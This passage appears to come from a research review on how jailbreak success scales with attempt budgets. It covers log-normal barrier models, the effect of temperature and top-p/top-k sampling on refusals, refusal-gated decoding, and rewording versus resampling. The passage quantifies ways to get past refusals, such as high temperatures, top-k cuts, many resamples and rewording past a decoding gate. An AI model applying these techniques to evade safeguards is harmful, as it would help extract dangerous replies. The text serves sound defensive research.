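Biroli calls $E$ the effective barrier. In the fits, $E$ roughly follows a bell curve across requests, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Since $E = -\ln p$, the logarithm of $p$ also roughly follows a bell curve, so $p$ is roughly log-normal.

The bell curve rules out a fixed exponent. A budget of $N$ breaks most requests with $p$ above $1/N$, which are those with $E$ below $\ln N$. Ten times as many attempts always raise this cut-off by the same amount, 2.3. Under a power law, the share of requests above the cut-off shrinks by the same factor each time. In a bell curve it shrinks by more and more. About 16% of requests lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, 2.3% more than two and 0.13% more than three, so the same step up divides the share by 7 the first time and by 17 the next. On log-log axes the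 failure rate keeps bending downwards, and for very large $N$ its local exponent, the steepness of the curve at budget $N$, approaches

$$b(N) \approx \frac{\ln N - m}{s^2}$$

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli measured a local exponent of 0.1 at $N = 2$ that rose above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

That range overstates the case against the power law. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so its curve starts nearly flat under almost any law. A low exponent at $N = 2$ is therefore not evidence for a log-normal spread. Hughes and colleagues fitted $-\ln(\text{ASR@}N)$, which has no such ceiling. For the same model and budget, Biroli's fitted values give an exponent of about 0.4 for that quantity instead of 0.1. The upper end of the range is also problematic, because by then a single request has begun to dominate the average.

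Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives a cleaner test because no single request accounts for more than half of its failure rate up to 5,000 attempts. The table compares the measured local exponents with two formulas. The first is the log-normal law, which Biroli fitted to separate, smaller runs. The second, in the last column, is a power law with an exponential factor. Its local exponent is $b + \mu N$, with $b$ and $\mu$ set to match the first and last measurements under the HarmBench judge.

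| N | Measured, Granite judge | Measured, HarmBench judge | Biroli's law, HarmBench judge | Power law with exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Under either judge, the measured exponent rises by 0.11 to 0.16 each time $N$ roughly triples. This doesn't match a fixed power law, which would keep the exponent constant, or an exponential factor, which would leave it almost unchanged at first and then raise it steeply. Under the Granite judge, a tenfold increase in attempts divides the attack failure rate by about 2 near $N = 30$ and by nearly 8 near $N = 3{,}000$, so a defender who extrapolated from the early part of the curve would underestimate how often jailbreaks succeed after many attempts.

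Biroli's law matches closely under the HarmBench judge and less well under Granite. For Granite at $N = 3{,}000$, a log-normal with the fitted mean and spread predicts an exponent of about 1.2, but the measured exponent is 0.89. The drift is therefore better established than the exact bell curve. Biroli's statistical tests could not distinguish the fitted values from a bell curve, but with 400 requests or fewer, such tests are weak evidence about the extreme tail, which determines the curve at large $N$. The spread also depends on which prompts are in the set. On 200 HarmBench requests, Biroli found that the mean barrier under the Granite judge ranged from 2.6 to 3.8 between topics, or a typical $p$ of about 7% for the easiest topic and 2% for the hardest.

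The drift may have gone unnoticed earlier because $-\ln(\text{ASR@}N)$ partly hides it. For that quantity, the exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under Granite would rise from roughly 0.5 at 30 attempts to 0.9 at 3,000, a gentle bend on a log-log plot much like the one Hughes and colleagues noticed for GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues' competing model, a Beta distribution of $p$, also has an exponent that rises at first, but it then levels off. Biroli's measurements show no levelling within this range.

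Biroli also looked for the barrier inside the models. A linear readout of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's internal state, taken before the reply began, predicted 69% of the variance in success between disturbances of the same request on held-out data. Shifting the noise in the direction that the readout associated with a lower barrier raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, an opposite shift lowered it to 2.2%, and shifts in random directions barely changed it. These experiments support the idea that each disturbance sets its own barrier, but they don't show how $E$ varies from one request to another, which determines the curve in $N$.

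### Where the slow tail comes from

The fitted values can be converted back into probabilities. The last column below shows the value of $p$ that separates the hardest 5% of requests from the rest, assuming $p$ is log-normally distributed across requests.

| Model | Mean barrier m | Spread s | Median p | p at the edge of the hardest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% | 29% |
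| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% | 0.3% |

These results don't rank the models by safety, because Biroli set the strength of the noise separately for most models so that a typical attempt would succeed a few percent of the time. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, however, got the same noise. Instruction tuning lowered the median $p$ about 40-fold and the $p$ at the edge of the hardest 5% of requests more than 400-fold. The base model has hardly any tail, since nearly every request succeeds within a few attempts. The tail that slows the tuned model's curve therefore comes from instruction tuning, which protected against some requests much better than others.

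Llama 3 8B, the earlier exception, appeared to have no resistant tail under Hughes and colleagues' character changes, yet a closely related model has the widest spread of the five under embedding noise. A request's difficulty depends on the attack as well as the model, and so does the shape of the curve.

Biroli uses the formula to advise defenders that, for the same mean barrier, an uneven defence holds up better against very large attempt budgets. With a mean of 4.4 and a narrow spread of 0.55, ASR@1 is only 1.4%, but 1,000 attempts break 99.8% of requests. With the same mean and a spread of 1.76, ASR@1 is 5.8%, but 1,000 attempts break only 93%. The wider spread also makes some requests very easy to break, so whether it is preferable depends on which requests end up in the protected group, and the formula does not determine that.

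### Does the exponential part belong to the model or to the list?

Biroli argues, against Halder and colleagues, that the curve for any finite list of requests ends as a plain exponential, once the hardest request accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures. The curve can therefore change from a power law to an exponential even if requests outside the list would have needed far more attempts to succeed.

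The long run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shows such a break under the Granite judge. The hardest of the 400 requests succeeded about once in 111 attempts. Beyond roughly that many attempts, the measured failure rate departs from the fitted law, and the local exponent jumps from about 2 to about 100. Biroli then drew 300 random subsets of the requests for each subset size. Each subset followed the law until its hardest request dominated the failure rate, which happened later in larger subsets. If the exponential were built into the model, with a minimum $p$ common to all requests, the break should settle at a fixed number of attempts as the number of requests grows.

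The arithmetic is sound, but a faulty judge produced this particular break. Biroli read a sample of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts and found that, on the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 replies flagged by Granite alone were harmful. The success rate measured for the hardest request was therefore mostly a rate of false alarms. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, five of the 400 requests had still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law puts the break at about 20,000, beyond the end of the run. The demonstration therefore shows how a finite list of requests bends a curve, but not that a model's real resistance runs out.

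False alarms could also produce the exponential factor in Halder and colleagues' law, because a judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of safe replies gives every request a minimum $p$. This can't be the whole explanation for their results, since the same judge scored the plain requests, whose curves stayed close to a power law. To explain the difference, the judge would have to raise more false alarms on replies to prompts with adversarial text. That is possible because such text can make replies odd, and having people read replies to the hardest requests would show whether it happens.

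The attacks also differ. Biroli tested only random disturbances, whereas Halder and colleagues added text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model comply. The barrier model doesn't cover such attacks, and the noise experiments don't rule out that an optimised prompt raises the minimum $p$ above zero for all requests.

The contrast that Halder and colleagues report between weak and strong attacks, however, can be explained without such a minimum. Biroli varied the strength of the noise on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct over 100 requests. The barriers had a mean of 6.8 and a spread of 1.6 at the weakest setting, compared with a mean of about 3 and a spread of about 0.5 at the strength used in the main experiments. The largest of 400 values from a bell curve typically lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the break near 80,000 attempts for the weak noise and near 100 for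 the strong noise. An experimenter who made a few thousand attempts would therefore see a clear exponential part with the strong noise and none with the weak noise, even though both curves follow the same law. Some of the narrowing in spread may again come from Granite's false alarms, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but any attack that makes every request easier would be expected to move the break in this direction.

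Running the subset test with optimised prompts on much longer lists would decide the matter by showing whether the break keeps moving. The lists will have to be very long if a strong attack also narrows the spread. For the main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, going from 400 requests to 4,000 would move the predicted break only from about 100 attempts to about 150. With the wider spread of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the break would move from about 11,000 attempts to about 37,000, which is easier to detect but takes far more attempts to reach. Until someone runs this test, the exponential factor fairly describes the curves that Halder and colleagues measured on their lists, but it is not evidence that a strong prompt leaves no nearly safe requests anywhere.

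Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, plotted success against the attacker's total computation rather than the number of attempts, so that they could compare attacks whose steps need very different amounts of computation. They tested four kinds of attack: numerical optimisation, prompts that a model refines itself, selection from many samples, and genetic search. They fitted the success scores with a saturating exponential, which climbs quickly and levels off at a ceiling. Attacks that rewrote prompts tended to need less computation than those based on numerical optimisation, and misinformation was usually easier to obtain than other kinds of harm.

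The saturating exponential does not directly contradict a power law in $N$, because the axes differ and most of these attacks learn from earlier steps. But for independent attempts that use equal resources, it would mean that all the breakable requests share one value of $p$ and the rest never break. The wide spread of difficulty in the other experiments makes that unlikely, so the curve is best read as a summary of how efficient an attack is over the tested range, and its ceiling as a product of the fitted formula.

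## How sampling temperature changes the success rate

Hughes et al. and Biroli sampled the replies for their main curves at T = 1. Changing the temperature changes the whole curve because it raises the per-attempt success probability $p$ for some requests and lowers it for others. The success rate on a single attempt can therefore stay almost the same while the rate after many attempts rises steeply.

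### A choice between two first tokens

Suppose that a model can begin its reply with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance. Let $m$ be the margin between them, the refusing token's raw score minus the complying token's. The softmax formula then gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m/T}}$$

With $m = 4$, the model leans towards refusing. Now add a second request with $m = -4$, where it leans just as strongly towards complying:

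| Temperature | p for m = 4 | p for m = −4 | ASR@1 for both | ASR@50 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 50% | 51% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 50% | 99.9% |

A higher temperature moves both requests' success probabilities towards 50%. One rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so a test with a single reply per request would show no change in the average success rate. Over 50 attempts, the request that almost always failed at the lower temperature now almost always succeeds at least once. The other request is still almost certain to succeed at least once, because its chance is 88% per attempt.

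The average stays at 50% only because the margins are symmetric around zero. If 80% of the requests have $m = 4$ and 20% have $m = -4$, ASR@1 rises from 20% at T = 0.5 to 21% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. Over the same temperatures, ASR@50 rises from 21% to 68% to nearly 100%. If the proportions are reversed, as might happen with a strong attack or weak safety tuning, ASR@1 falls from 80% at T = 0.5 to 73% at T = 2.

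Temperature also affects how steeply the failure rate falls with $N$. When $p$ is small, its value at temperature $T$ is approximately its $T = 1$ value raised to the power $1/T$. Suppose the failure rate at $T = 1$ falls as $N^{-b}$, so the share of requests with $p$ below a small $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^b$. At temperature $T$, a request has $p$ below $\varepsilon$ only if its $p$ at $T = 1$ was below $\varepsilon^T$. The share is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{bT}$, and the failure rate falls as $N^{-bT}$. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts would halve the failure rate at $T = 1$ and quarter it at $T = 2$. This is a prediction of the two-token model and still has to be tested against a measured curve.

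### What the two-token model leaves out

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens that fit neither reply. If we add 100,000 of them to the example with $m = 4$, each scoring 15 points below the refusing token, they share about 3% of the probability at T = 1 and 98% at T = 2. The complying token's chance is 1.7% at T = 1 and 0.2% at T = 2. In this version, compliance rises to about 2.5% near T = 1.2 and then falls, because the model mostly writes nonsense at higher temperatures.

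The same risk applies at every later token. If each token has a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 200-token reply has only a 13% chance of avoiding this throughout. A harmful reply has to stay coherent long enough to be useful, so a temperature that makes the model more likely to start one can also derail it before it is complete.

The first token doesn't determine whether the model refuses, either. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals begin on JailbreakBench, another set of test prompts. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91 of the harmful requests, and 87 of those refusals opened with the same four words of apology. At T = 2, 43% of its replies to the refused requests departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. Yet about 93% of all replies to the refused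 requests were still refusals. Qwen often refuses even after an unusual start, so the two-token model overstates the effect of one unlikely token.

### A flat average over a changing distribution

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of decoding settings, starting from an experiment by Huang and colleagues. That experiment had reported success on 89% of requests for Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG's optimised strings. For each request, Huang and colleagues drew eight replies at each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model chose the best of the 392 for the judge, while GCG got only one reply per request. The gap could therefore come from the settings or from the number of tries.

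To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to every request at every setting. They used the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 and the same 100 MaliciousInstruct requests. The settings varied the temperature up to 1, the $k$ of top-k or the threshold of top-p, for a total of 240,100 replies per model. They then added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. They judged the replies with the classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained.

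On the 13B model, ASR@1 stayed near 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature, $k$, and the top-p threshold. An ASR@1 of 20% is compatible with an ASR@49 anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%. On the 7B model, ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature.

In histograms of the 13B model's success probabilities, most requests sat close to 0 or 1 at low temperatures. As the temperature rose, many requests that had usually succeeded became less reliable, while more of those near 0 gained a small chance of success. These changes roughly cancelled in the average success rate for a single attempt. Over 49 attempts they don't cancel, because a request that goes from $p = 0$ to $p = 0.05$ gains a 92% chance of at least one success, while one that drops from 0.95 to 0.75 loses practically nothing. The two-token example with 80% of requests at $m = 4$ shows the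 same pattern, and its one-shot rate also changes noticeably only at the top of the temperature range.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding setting does not raise success by itself, and that the gain comes from combining varied sampling with many tries. This rightly corrects Huang and colleagues, who had described models as more vulnerable under particular settings. But temperature still adds risk, because someone who can try 49 times can succeed on more requests at the higher setting.

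In a second test on Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods, sent each one unaltered, and drew 50 replies at T = 2. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60%. However, the two studies used different judges, the classifier may have marked some incoherent text as harmful, and some of the requests were mild, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of danger, but the result still supports comparing any new attack with the same number of plain resamples.

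Larsen measured the same spread in replies on newer models. The figures below give the share of the 876 requests for which five replies at the same temperature did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance).

| Temperature | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
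| 0.7 | 20.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 22.8% | 23.6% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

Much of the increase occurs between T = 0 and T = 0.3, and on Qwen 3 8B practically all of it does, so sampling at a low temperature is not close to greedy decoding in this respect. Some of the disagreements at T = 0 occur because the judge sometimes labelled the same text differently. The share of fully compliant replies was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that replies at this temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request, which is plausible, but the labels alone can't confirm it.

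### The part of the barrier that temperature does not move

The two-token model makes a strong quantitative claim, that a small $p$ changes as $p(1)^{1/T}$. In Biroli's barrier model, temperature acts on only part of the resistance. For one request under one fixed disturbance, the success probability is

$$p(T) = e^{-a-\eta/T}$$

Here $a$ is the part that belongs to the request (written $\alpha$ earlier), and $\eta$ is the part that changes with each disturbance. At T = 1 this is $e^{-a-\eta}$. Using that value to eliminate $\eta$ gives a rule for any other temperature:

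$$p(T) = e^{-a(1-1/T)}\,p(1)^{1/T}$$

If $a = 0$, temperature acts on the whole barrier, and the rule reduces to $p(1)^{1/T}$. A positive $a$ weakens the effect in both directions. With $a = 2$ and $p(1) = 0.01$, the two rules compare as follows:

| Temperature | p, with a = 2 | Attempts for a 50% chance | p, pure 1/T rule | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.074% | 938 | 0.01% | 6,932 |
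| 1 | 1% | 69 | 1% | 69 |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 29 | 4.6% | 15 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 19 | 10% | 7 |

$p$ cannot exceed $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, at any temperature under Biroli's rule. With the pure rule, $p$ would approach 100% as the temperature rises, which is clearly wrong for a model that writes nonsense at extreme temperatures.

Biroli tested the rule on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 100 requests, 100 disturbances of each and 300 replies to every disturbed prompt. After fitting $a$ for each request at T = 1, Biroli used the same disturbances to predict the success rates at T = 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, and compared the predictions with new replies. The error was 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than that of the pure 1/T rule, which predicted success rates that were too low at low temperatures and too high at high ones. Biroli also refitted $a$ at each temperature, and its typical value stayed roughly constant, as the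 theory requires.

This is a real prediction because the fit didn't use the other temperatures. But almost any rule that dampened the effect of temperature would have beaten this competitor. The judge's errors may also explain part of the damping. Granite Guardian produced many false alarms on this model, and a false-alarm rate that stays the same at every temperature looks the same as a part of the barrier that doesn't depend on temperature. The test also covered only one small model at temperatures up to 1.5, which is limited evidence for a general law.

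The law applies to a fixed disturbance. If every attempt uses a new one, what counts is the average over disturbances, which in Biroli's model is

$$\langle p(T)\rangle = e^{-a}\,\frac{\beta T}{1+\beta T}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of the exponential distribution that $\eta$ follows. When $\beta T$ is small, this average grows only in proportion to T. Some disturbances happen to have a very low $\eta$, so they work at almost any temperature, and they supply much of the average. For the fixed disturbance in the table, going from T = 0.5 to T = 2 multiplies $p$ by 50. For the average over disturbances, the same change can never multiply it by more than 4. An attacker who rewords each attempt therefore has much less to gain from temperature than one who resends the same text.

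The formula also implies that temperature affects some models more than others. With Biroli's typical fitted values, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would multiply the average by about 1.5 on Gemma-2-9B-it, 2.7 on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 3.3 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In these fits, Gemma's resistance comes mostly from $a$ and Llama's mostly from $\eta$. Biroli varied the temperature only on the small Qwen model, so the figures for the other two are untested.

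### The effect depends on the attack

Under greedy decoding, whether a request succeeds depends only on the sign of the margin $m$. A request with $m = 0.5$ never succeeds at T = 0 but succeeds 38% of the time at T = 1, while one with $m = 10$ almost never succeeds at either temperature. How much temperature raises an attack's success rate therefore depends on how many requests the model only narrowly refuses under that attack.

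Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, ran three published attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat at different temperatures, using 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. One of the attacks, LAA, uses the model's token probabilities to search for text to add to the request. Its success rate rose from 2% (1 request) at T = 0 to 20% (10 requests) at T = 1. LAA's original results were also from T = 1, so testing it with greedy decoding (T = 0) misses much of its apparent strength.

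PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, had success rates between 0% and 18%, with no clear trend across temperatures. With so few successes among 50 requests, a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed.

The system prompt also affected the success rate. Park and colleagues repeated the attacks with five harmless system prompts that gave the model a personality. At T = 0, the one describing a conscientious person raised LAA's success rate from 2% to 58%. As the temperature rose, the differences between system prompts shrank under LAA but grew under AutoDAN, the attack that evolves readable prompts. Park and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's text largely determines a greedy reply, and that random sampling weakens its influence enough for the system prompt to matter. Their data don't test this explanation, but they do show that a temperature effect measured with one attack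 and system prompt may not hold for another combination, even on the same model.

### Top-p and top-k cuts

The choice between top-p and top-k can determine whether temperature has any effect. In the two-token example with $m = 4$, the refusing token has 98.2% of the probability at T = 1. A top-p threshold of 0.9 keeps only that token, so the model always refuses until the temperature reaches about T = 1.8. At that point the refusing token's share drops below 90%, so top-p also keeps the complying token, whose probability jumps from 0 to 10%. Top-k with $k \geq 2$ keeps the complying token at every temperature.

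*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. Its program, Boa, searches for harmful replies that a given decoding setting could produce. Boa first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it spends up to ten minutes per request exploring the tree of possible replies token by token, guided by a judge that scores partial replies. A reply counts only if it is at least 1/10,000 as probable as a typical reply of the same length.

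Boa found a harmful reply for 24% of 128 requests under the model's default setting (top-p with a threshold of 0.9 at T = 0.6). Under top-k, it found one for more than 90%, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to cases where the model is confident in its refusal. In these cases, top-p removes nearly every other token, whereas top-k always keeps $k$ tokens, however improbable they are.

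These are discovery rates for a guided search, and an attacker who only resamples would do worse. Under the default setting, ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found harmful replies for 11.7% of the requests, about half of Boa's rate. The gap could be much larger under top-k, since the search is designed to explore unlikely branches. The probability threshold is also lower under a looser sampling cutoff, because typical replies are less probable, so rarer harmful replies qualify. The result therefore shows that top-k leaves many more harmful replies possible, but not how many attempts it would take to draw one.

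Lin and colleagues also found 30 requests for which the search failed under the default setting but succeeded under every alternative they tried. They suspect that safety tuning has adapted too closely to the default decoder. The top-p cutoff alone could also produce this pattern, because a complying token just outside the top-p group comes back as soon as the group gets larger. A looser cutoff doesn't always expose a model, though. Boa found nothing on a model defended by latent adversarial training, which trains it to behave safely when its internal state is disturbed, and the rate rose only to 2.3% with top-k at $k = 5$.

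Default sampling settings differ between model families. Lin and colleagues list T = 0.6 with only top-p for Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0.6 with top-p and top-k for Qwen 3 8B, and T = 1 with both for Gemma 3 4B. Differences between models tested at their defaults therefore partly reflect these settings.

### Very high temperatures

Top-p, the safer cut at T = 1, loses its protective effect when the distribution becomes flat enough. In the example with 100,000 nonsense tokens at T = 2, a threshold of 0.9 keeps about 90,000 of them, so the output is mainly gibberish and the complying token's chance is below 0.3%. Top-k with $k = 20$ discards almost all the nonsense, which keeps the text readable and gives the complying token a chance of about 12%.

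When Howard and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p threshold of 0.9, an automatic detector classed 70.5% of the replies as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. An attacker gains nothing by raising the temperature that far with this setting, because almost every reply is unusable. The text stayed coherent when they switched the model to p-less sampling, which adapts its cutoff to how spread out the probabilities are. Methods of this kind make high temperatures useful for creative writing, but they also remove the practical obstacle to using high temperatures against refusals.

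The experiment covered seven open-weight models, including the recent Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.8-27B. The 2,650 prompts came from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak, and roughly half were harmless. For each model, Howard and colleagues selected the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies to each at three temperatures. Three classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives the share of these initially refused prompts that received at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. The last column is for Howard and colleagues' proposed remedy.

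| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2 with refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

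Every model refused less reliably as the temperature rose. Most of the models had already answered at least a tenth of these prompts within ten tries at T = 1, so T = 2 worsens an existing weakness. Larger models were not obviously safer, since the 27-billion-parameter model had the second-highest jailbreak success rate at T = 2.

The figures are not jailbreak success rates, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and a reply that isn't a refusal may contain nothing dangerous. The selection also favours an increase, because it includes only prompts on which the model leaned towards refusing. In the two-token model, these prompts have a positive margin, so a higher temperature can only raise $p$. The selection leaves out requests that might become harder for an attacker at higher temperatures. For prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7 to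 1.4% of the replies at T = 2 were harmful.

### Refusal-gated decoding

The remedy relies on refusals beginning predictably. Before sampling, the decoder greedily generates up to three tokens and compares them with a list of refusal openings. If the tokens stop matching, the decoder discards them and samples a reply from the original prompt at the high temperature. If they still match, it continues greedily and returns the finished refusal, unless the text later departs from the list. A prompt that passes this check gets exactly the same distribution of replies as it would without the check, so the user keeps the variety that a high temperature provides.

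At T = 2, models using ordinary sampling still refused 91.9% of the prompts they refused under greedy decoding, averaged across the models and prompt sets. The gate raised this to 98.3% and added 2.2 to 4.3% to the typical waiting time for prompts the model would answer anyway. A version that first examines the model's internal state, and skips the check when the outcome is clear, reduced this increase to 0.5% or less.

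The benefit is larger over repeated attempts than these averages suggest. A prompt that the gate catches gets the same refusal every time, so its $p$ drops to practically zero and resending it is useless. The prompts it misses are sampled as usual, with the same success probability as before. At T = 2, the gate missed 20% of the refused prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, often because the model declined in words that were not on the list, but only 2.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. With more attempts on the same prompts, the rates in the last column could therefore rise towards about 20% and 2.5%, but hardly any further. Llama's 2.0% after ten attempts is already close to that limit.

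Each new wording of a prompt gets its own greedy check. An attacker can therefore get around the limit by rewording the prompt until one version doesn't trigger a refusal and the gate lets it through. Howard and colleagues say the method adds no protection for harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding. They also offer no formal guarantee for other harmful prompts, because the result depends on the list of openings and on the greedy check giving the same text each time.

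The gate is software outside the weights. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can build the gate into its server and still let them choose any temperature. Someone who has downloaded the weights also chooses the decoder, so they can run the model without the gate. Only a change to the weights can help against that person, and it would have to keep the probability of harmful replies low at every temperature and truncation setting.

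## Fresh replies and reworded prompts as separate sources of chance

"A hundred attempts" can mean a hundred replies to one prompt, which is how Chouldechova and colleagues counted them, or one reply to each of a hundred rewordings of it, which is how Hughes and colleagues did. Researchers report both as a success rate after N samples, but the two rates follow different curves even when a single attempt is equally likely to succeed in either case.

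Suppose that half of all possible wordings of a request have a success probability of 0.2 and the other half have 0. One reply to a random wording succeeds 10% of the time. The result of ten attempts depends on how the tester divides them:

| Wordings | Replies to each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 56% |
| 5 | 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |

Suppose half of all wordings never work and the other half succeed on 20% of replies. If a tester picks one wording at random and samples ten replies, the chance of at least one success is 0% for a wording that never works and $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, for one that can, which averages to about 45%. If the tester instead picks a new wording at random for each of the ten attempts, each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success rises to $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

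Both designs produce one success per ten attempts on average, but replies to the same wording are correlated, so their successes cluster. When at least one of ten replies to the same wording succeeds, an average of 2.2 do, compared with 1.5 for ten separate wordings. The extra successes don't raise the success rate. After nine failures on one wording, the tester is probably using one that rarely works, and the tenth reply has only a 2.4% chance of succeeding, compared with 10% for a new wording.

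### A formula with two budgets

Biroli gives a formula that covers both designs. $N$ now counts only the wordings, and $M$ is the number of replies to each, so the total number of attempts is $NM$. If request $i$ has success probability $p_{i,a}$ under wording $a$, then for $K$ requests

$$\text{ASR@}(N,M) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-\Big(\big\langle(1-p_{i,a})^M\big\rangle_a\Big)^N\right]$$

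All $M$ replies to one wording fail with probability $(1-p_{i,a})^M$. The angle brackets denote the average of this probability over the wordings that the method might produce, and raising that average to the power $N$ gives the probability that all $N$ wordings fail.

For $M = 1$, the bracket is one minus the average success probability, so the spread between wordings makes no difference. For $M = 2$, the chance that two replies to the same wording both fail exceeds the chance that single replies to two separate wordings both fail by exactly the variance of $p$ across wordings. In the example, these chances are 0.82 and 0.81, and the variance is 0.01. Biroli proves that, for the same total number of attempts on a request, repeating a wording never gives a higher success rate than using a new one each time.

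The loss is small as long as no wording is likely to succeed twice. In Biroli's barrier model, $p$ can't exceed $e^{-\alpha}$ under any wording, where $\alpha$ is the part of the barrier that belongs to the request. The two budgets are therefore interchangeable only while $M$ is far below $e^{\alpha}$. With the typical fitted values, this limit is about 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 8.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 15 for Gemma-2-9B-it. (Noise in the embeddings took the place of rewording in these runs.)

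These limits affect comparisons between models. For a typical request on Gemma, the fitted model estimates a success rate of about 39% after ten attempts, whether they use ten disturbances or ten replies to one disturbance. On Llama, the estimate is 55% with ten disturbances but only 28% with ten replies to one, because a few disturbances work very well and most hardly work at all. Llama therefore looks more vulnerable than Gemma in the first design and less vulnerable in the second.

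The limit also depends on the judge. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it rose from about 6 replies to about 110 when HarmBench's stricter classifier replaced Granite Guardian, because hardly any disturbance then had a success probability above 1%. So there is no general number of replies below which a tester can ignore the distinction.

### Rewording against resending the original

Testers usually compare rewording with plain resampling, which means sending the original request repeatedly. Plain resampling differs from the one-wording case above, where the wording is chosen at random. In the example, ten replies to the original include at least one success 89% of the time if it is one of the good wordings, and never if it is one of the bad ones.

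When every attempt uses a new rewording, the chance of success depends only on the average $p$ over rewordings. The comparison therefore shows whether that average is higher than the original prompt's $p$, not whether variety itself helps.

Hughes and colleagues compared rewording the prompt with resampling the same prompt, over 500 attempts at T = 1. According to the paper's cost table, rewording reached a success rate of about 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% on GPT-4o, though the main text swaps the last two figures. These rates were 3.5 to 22 times those of plain resampling, which implies that plain resampling reached between about 3% and 20%. All six models in the text comparison are closed.

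These figures probably overstate the advantage of rewording. Hughes and colleagues estimated the rewording rates by resampling runs that stopped at the first success, which inflates the rates at small budgets. A correction based on the slope of the published figures lowers the three rates to roughly 15%, 47% and 55%. The plain runs ended at 500 attempts, so their final rates aren't inflated in this way. Rewording still succeeds clearly more often on Claude and GPT-4o, but on Gemini the ratio of success rates falls from 3.5 to about 2.

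Hughes and colleagues suggest that rewording works by making the model's output more random. With one reply per wording, this can help only by raising the average $p$. That is likely when the original prompt's $p$ is close to zero, because rewording can hardly lower it and a few wordings with a higher $p$ are enough to raise the average.

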